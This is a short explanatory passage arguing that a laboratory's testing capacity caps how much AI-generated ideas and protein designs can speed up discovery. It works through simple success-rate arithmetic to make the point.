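More ideas can help a laboratory that can't test any faster, but only if it can tell which ones are promising. Suppose it tests ten ideas a month and one in ten works. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, and its backlog grows by ten. If AI can also pick out the promising ideas, the laboratory can test both of the good ones and make two discoveries. With enough ideas and perfect judgement, it could make ten discoveries a month, but no more, because it can run only ten tests. Better choices could still make each discovery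 more important.

The same ceiling applies to an AI that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. If one design in nine works, and designs succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Perfect designs would give nine times as many successes per test. The laboratory would then need only one protein instead of 20, but it would still have to make it, test whether it binds, and spend months or years finding out whether it does anything useful in a living body.
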